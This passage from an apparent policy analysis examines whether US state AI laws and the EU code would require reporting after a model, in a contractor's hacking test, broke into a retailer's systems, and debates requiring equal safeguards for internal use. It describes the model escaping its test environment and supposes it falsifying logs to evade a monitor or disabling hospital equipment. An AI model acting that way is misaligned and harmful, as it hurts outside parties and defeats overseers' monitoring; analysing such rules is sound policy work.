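- Deception by the model that undermines its developer's controls or monitoring and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

The break-in probably meets none of these. The model used an open connection and a weak password, and it didn't deceive its developer. If it had falsified its logs to hide from the developer's monitor, the fourth item might apply, because the test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception. The developer would still have to decide whether the episode demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the laws don't specify how to measure that. It is also unclear whether deceiving a monitor run by the contractor would count.

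| Jurisdiction | Whom the developer tells | Deadline if the duty applies | Likely answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | Office of Emergency Services | May 18, 15 days after discovery | Probably no duty without deception |
| New York | Office within the Department of Financial Services | May 6, within 72 hours | The same, and only if the model has a link to the state |
| Illinois | Emergency management agency and attorney general | May 6, within 72 hours | Probably no duty without deception |
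| EU | AI Office | May 8, under the code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches | Unclear whether the Act covers the test |

The EU deadline comes from the code as published in July 2025 and assumes that the developer has signed it. The code's reporting duty applies throughout a model's life and sets a much lower threshold for harm, so a report is most likely to be mandatory in the EU. But that depends on how the dispute over research and testing is resolved.

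All these deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident or has good reason to believe it has happened, so a developer that took three months to notice could still report on time. The contractor may know sooner, but the state reporting duties fall on companies that train frontier models. The laws don't specify whether the contractor's knowledge counts as the developer's, so their contract should require the contractor to notify the developer immediately.

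The states also have a 24-hour rule for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. If the model had disabled equipment at a hospital but nobody had been hurt yet, the event wouldn't meet the loss-of-control definition, so the rule might not cover even this emergency.

It is also unclear whether the quarterly summary must cover the contractor's test. The laws don't treat the test as deployment, and they don't clearly treat it as internal use, so a company could leave it out of both kinds of report. But if the company's framework promised verified sandboxes for outside tests, the company may have broken that promise and could be fined even without a reportable incident.

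The retailer can submit its own report to the states, which may review it but don't have to. Laws on computer crime and data breaches still apply, and may help the retailer and its customers more than the AI laws do.

### Whether the law should require equal safeguards

Kwon and Casper argue that internal use of a comparable system should trigger the security and safety requirements that developers already meet for public products. Developers have already built many of these safeguards, so extending them should cost less than inventing new ones. A legal duty would also ease competitive pressure, because isolated development environments and close monitoring of insiders are expensive and slow, and a company that adopts them alone may fall behind.

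The main objection is that a law requiring identical safeguards would hinder research. It would prohibit hacking tests without classifiers, which companies need to produce the risk assessments that the same laws make them summarize. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that the line between research and use is hard to draw. A strict rule could burden useful experiments, but a generous exemption would let companies call almost anything research.

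One proposal is to look at how a system is used, including whether the company relies on its work, whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. Regulators would have trouble checking these facts. A limit on the total computing used to run a model would be easier to verify, but it could miss small, risky tests. It would probably have caught OpenAI's July test, which involved tens of thousands of agents, but not necessarily a few runs at a contractor.

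Confidentiality is a good argument against publishing every detail, but a much weaker one against requiring safeguards or letting an inspector see them. Reports on internal models could reveal trade secrets, and a list of unmonitored systems would be very useful to an attacker. The state laws already allow redactions and keep incident reports confidential, and Illinois lets companies require auditors to read documents on site without taking notes. Kwon and Casper point out that US nuclear plants have resident government inspectors and that drug companies submit trial plans before testing begins.

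A duty to provide equivalent protection would answer most of the research objection. A company could still run a test without classifiers under a recorded, time-limited exemption, as long as other safeguards limited the same danger. Auditors like those Illinois will require could check the exemption records against actual runs. The penalties would probably have to rise too. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, compared with the EU's 3%.
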